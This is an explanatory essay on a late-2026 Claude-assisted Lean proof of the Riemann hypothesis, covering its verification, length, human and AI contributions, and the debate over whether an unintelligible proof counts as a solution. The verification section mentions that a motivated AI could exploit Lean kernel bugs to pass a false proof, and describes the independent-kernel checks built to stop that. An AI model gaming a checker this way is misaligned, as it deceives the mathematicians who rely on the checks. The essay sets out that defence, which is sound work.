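Bernhard Riemann put it differently in 1859, in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. A zero of this function with real part β can contribute an error of about n^β to the estimated count of primes up to n. The function has harmless zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others have β = 1/2. By October 2026 an AI proof had shown that β is never more than 7/8. For n equal to a trillion, and ignoring logarithms, that allows an error of about 30 billion, while the full hypothesis allows about a million. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had made sense of that proof, unlike other recent ones by AI.

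On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean files, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Reading it at a line a second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days. The archive also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

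Alpöge wrote that a prose version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post, but said a few days later that the number had been a joke. The Taiwanese news report *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (自由時報, 2026) relays his apology and his assurance that the result stands. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would still take over eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

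### How the Lean community checked it

The day after the announcement, the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared their "full confidence" in the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons.

1. The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The archive compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
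3. The archive proves that statement and no other. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The logic is valid. Several checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The statement is short enough to read:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

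Here ζ is the zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because the function is undefined at 1.

The third check rules out proofs that succeed only because a term has been redefined. Someone could write a file that defines "Riemann hypothesis" to mean 1 + 1 = 2 and then proves it, and the file would compile without errors.

The fourth deals with faults in Lean itself. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. A false proof would now have to get past several separately written kernels. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the kernels on an exported file containing only the proof, so that malicious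 code in the original could not affect the check.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the results of checking the proof and instructions for repeating the checks. On a large computer, the checker con-leche took just over three minutes to accept about 1.5 million definitions and theorems. Another checker reached its step limit on five of the files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checks leave no serious doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody needed to know why it is true to run them.

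### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns curves over number systems with finitely many elements. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeated roots as often as they occur. Suppose that we can construct one that has a root at each of N points, repeated m times at every point. Then

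mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 100 tenfold roots, so constructing one with a tenfold root at each such point shows that there are at most 100 of these points. Calculus makes repeated roots easy to recognise. For example, (t − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at t = 2. But the original hypothesis is about whole numbers, and it is unclear what differentiating a whole number would mean.

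In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they got round this. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". For example, Claude suggested using a chain of √X theta lifts for a sum over primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts when X is a million. Theta lifts are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and the proof uses a chain of them to imitate repeated roots. Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish fellow mathematicians. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

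Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and he announced the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut. Maier reports that he denies any cynical motive for the timing. Alpöge gives up much of the credit for the most famous proof of his career, but his account also makes his employer's product look good. If his account is accurate, a person chose the problem and the general approach, and the model came up with much of the rest. Alpöge admits that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, so even the proof's human author can't explain all of it.

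### How much of the proof people have read

Part of the difficulty came from how Alpöge released the proof. Landymore quotes him as writing that he couldn't produce anything readable, so he had aimed for length, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. He seems to have been right, since on 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems in about 300,000 lines, with a compact edition of 76,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and all six kernels accepted it.

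Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also produced a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, a bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, which it doesn't prove. Readers can therefore follow the end of the argument but have to rely on Lean for much of the middle.

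Other mathematicians and programmers started on the same work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, again drafted by an AI, that states exactly which steps it accepts without proof. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to families of number fields, though its result still assumes three published theorems. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

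This is quick progress for a proof that was two weeks old, but an outline falls far short of an explanation. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Zador's map and the comparison with Deep Blue

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador tries to show what kind of proof it is without following the argument. With Claude's help, he sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics. He then assigned each file of the Lean proof to a field, based on the names of the file and the results in it, and counted how often a step in one field relies on a step in another.

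He compared five proofs. AI helped to find those of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, and people found the other three, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. The Riemann proof came first on both of his measures. It covers 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join different fields. (The count of fields allows for uneven use, so a proof with nearly all its steps in one field scores close to 1 even if it touches ten others.)

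The map is at most suggestive. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated the whole map, and he assigned the steps of two of the proofs more roughly than the rest. The map also covers five proofs of five different theorems, and there is no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it can't show whether AI tends to combine fields or whether the hypothesis requires it. If most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary, some of the 12 fields may have been too. Mapping Sernau's shorter version would show how many fields it still uses.

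Zador thinks Claude's approach resembles Deep Blue's, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further through the possible moves than any person could. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a proof is a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. An AI that has read the literature of every field can search that tree more widely than a specialist.

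The search can't have been as blind as the comparison suggests, though the comparison is right about breadth. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, it could examine about 7 × 10¹⁴ possibilities in the 41 days of Alpöge's timeline, enough to try every sequence of 49 yes-or-no choices. A computer a billion times faster could try every sequence of 79. A proof with hundreds of thousands of steps involves far more choices, so good proposals must have ruled out nearly all the possibilities in advance, as they did in the search for the Jacobian counterexample. The map can't show how, because it includes only the finished path and not the failed attempts.

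Zador recalls that in March Terence Tao expected a problem like this to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. A new connection fits both Alpöge's description and the 29%.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that results like this one fall short of solving the problem. In September, after OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, they set out this view in *After Math* (2026). The paper distinguishes a logical proof, which is a valid deduction that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could write a long, valid deduction without first having the ideas. Now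 a logical proof can exist without an intelligible one, but De Toffoli and Duede hold that a real solution needs both. With only the logical proof, mathematicians have an answer they don't understand, like the 42 that a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

De Toffoli and Duede apply the argument to the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They add that a proof gives someone a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians trust one another's results in practice, but in principle each can check the proof alone.

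The Lean and Mathlib communities consider the truth of the result settled and hope that others will now explain the ideas. Aaronson also expects the proof to stand, but he thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that the answer is already useful on its own, because mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" and can now drop the "if". Maier mentions a new example, in which volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, an upper limit on the sum of a number's divisors.

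"Empty triumph" is therefore too harsh. An answer that turns hundreds of conditional theorems into unconditional ones does far more than 42 did. The point about trust is also weaker than it looks, because anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the checks without relying on Alpöge or Lean. Mathematicians already accept theorems that no one person has checked by hand. The proof of the four-colour theorem has depended on a computer since 1976, and the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages by about a hundred people. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that somebody understood each part of the classification. That is a real difference, because nobody understood large parts of Alpöge's archive when he released it.

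They are right that a correct answer doesn't give mathematicians everything they want from a proof. They are also fair about the opposite failure, an argument that people can follow but that doesn't establish its conclusion. In the same week, for example, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents formalised it in Lean, found 293 false statements, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis.

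Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "proof". Both sides think the theorem is true and that people should try to explain it, but they would divide the credit differently. If a proof has to be intelligible, Alpöge and Claude found an answer, and whoever first makes the argument clear will complete the solution.

### From generating a proof to digesting it

Three months before the announcement, Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* replaced the question of what counts as a proof with a series of stages. Someone has to generate a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept it. Finally, the field works the result into its textbooks, in its most natural form and with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage, which he calls canonicalization, the slowest and most valuable.

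| Stage | The Riemann proof by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generation | Finished on 16 November, by Alpöge's timeline |
| Verification | Certified on 21 November |
| Explanation | Partial guides that leave some steps to Lean |
| Digestion and acceptance | First talks and a first extension of the method |
| Canonicalization | Not begun |

On the day of the announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them. A result about an idealised fluid came first because it had a readable proof as well as a Lean version. A stronger Navier–Stokes result came second because its strategy was clear but its paper needed more work. The Riemann proof came last. All three had proofs in Lean, so they could not have been ranked by whether they had been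 verified.

Tao's view of what should follow is close to De Toffoli and Duede's. He thinks authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, and he would call a proof that no human can explain "incomplete" even after formal verification. This rule makes sense for journals, but if it had applied to every kind of release, Sernau, Rubinstein and the others who began to explain the Lean files within days would not have had access to them.

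AI already helps with explanation, but Tao warns that it can also remove clues that readers need. When people write up a proof, they leave traces of their difficulties, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. An AI can polish these away, leaving a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. The guides to the Riemann proof may have this problem because AI systems drafted them for people who didn't yet know which steps were hard.

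### What the proof shows about Claude

People can't follow the proof because it is long, draws on many fields and came without comments. Their difficulty isn't evidence that Claude failed to understand it, just as a chess champion's notebook would be useless to someone who didn't know the notation, however well the champion understood the game. The Lean checks don't show that Claude understood the proof either, because a system with a reliable checker can succeed even if most of its proposals are confused.

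Alpöge's example is better evidence of understanding. Choosing a chain of √X theta lifts meant seeing how a method for polynomials might carry over to whole numbers and how long the chain had to be for it to work. On the ability account, a mathematician who made that choice for good reasons would understand a great deal. But one suggestion that Alpöge picked out afterwards doesn't show why it was made, or how many other suggestions failed.

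If understanding involves finding a compact model, then shortening the proof from 17 million lines to 300,000 also looks like a step towards it. Some of the reduction may have taken no insight, since a program can delete a lemma, run Lean again and keep the change if everything still compiles. People also worked on shortening the proof, so the reduction isn't all Claude's work.

An earlier, partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is better documented. Claude found it in August while trying to solve the whole problem. Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical of the finding and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces the work of one copy of the model, which ranked the ways its argument could be wrong and put "Too strong to be new" first. The copy that coordinated the project also thought the result was probably wrong.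 Both were too pessimistic, because the proof later passed Lean's checks. Such doubts are sensible but take little understanding of the mathematics, since anyone who knows how often people announce false proofs of famous conjectures would share them.

The understanding may also be spread across many sessions. Seventeen million lines are probably far more than a model can take in at once, so different sessions must have worked on different parts. Each session might have understood its own part, as each contributor to the classification of finite simple groups did, while no session understood the whole. That would help explain why guides drafted with Claude's help still leave steps unproved.

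What-if questions would reveal more about a model's understanding than the proof would. For example, the Davenport-Heilbronn function shares an important symmetry with the zeta function but has zeros off the critical line, where all of zeta's nontrivial zeros lie if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Any correct proof of the hypothesis must therefore fail at some step if we substitute that function for zeta. A model that understood the proof should be able to find that step and explain why it fails. It should also be able to predict what would go wrong with a chain much shorter than √X, and people could check both answers in Lean.
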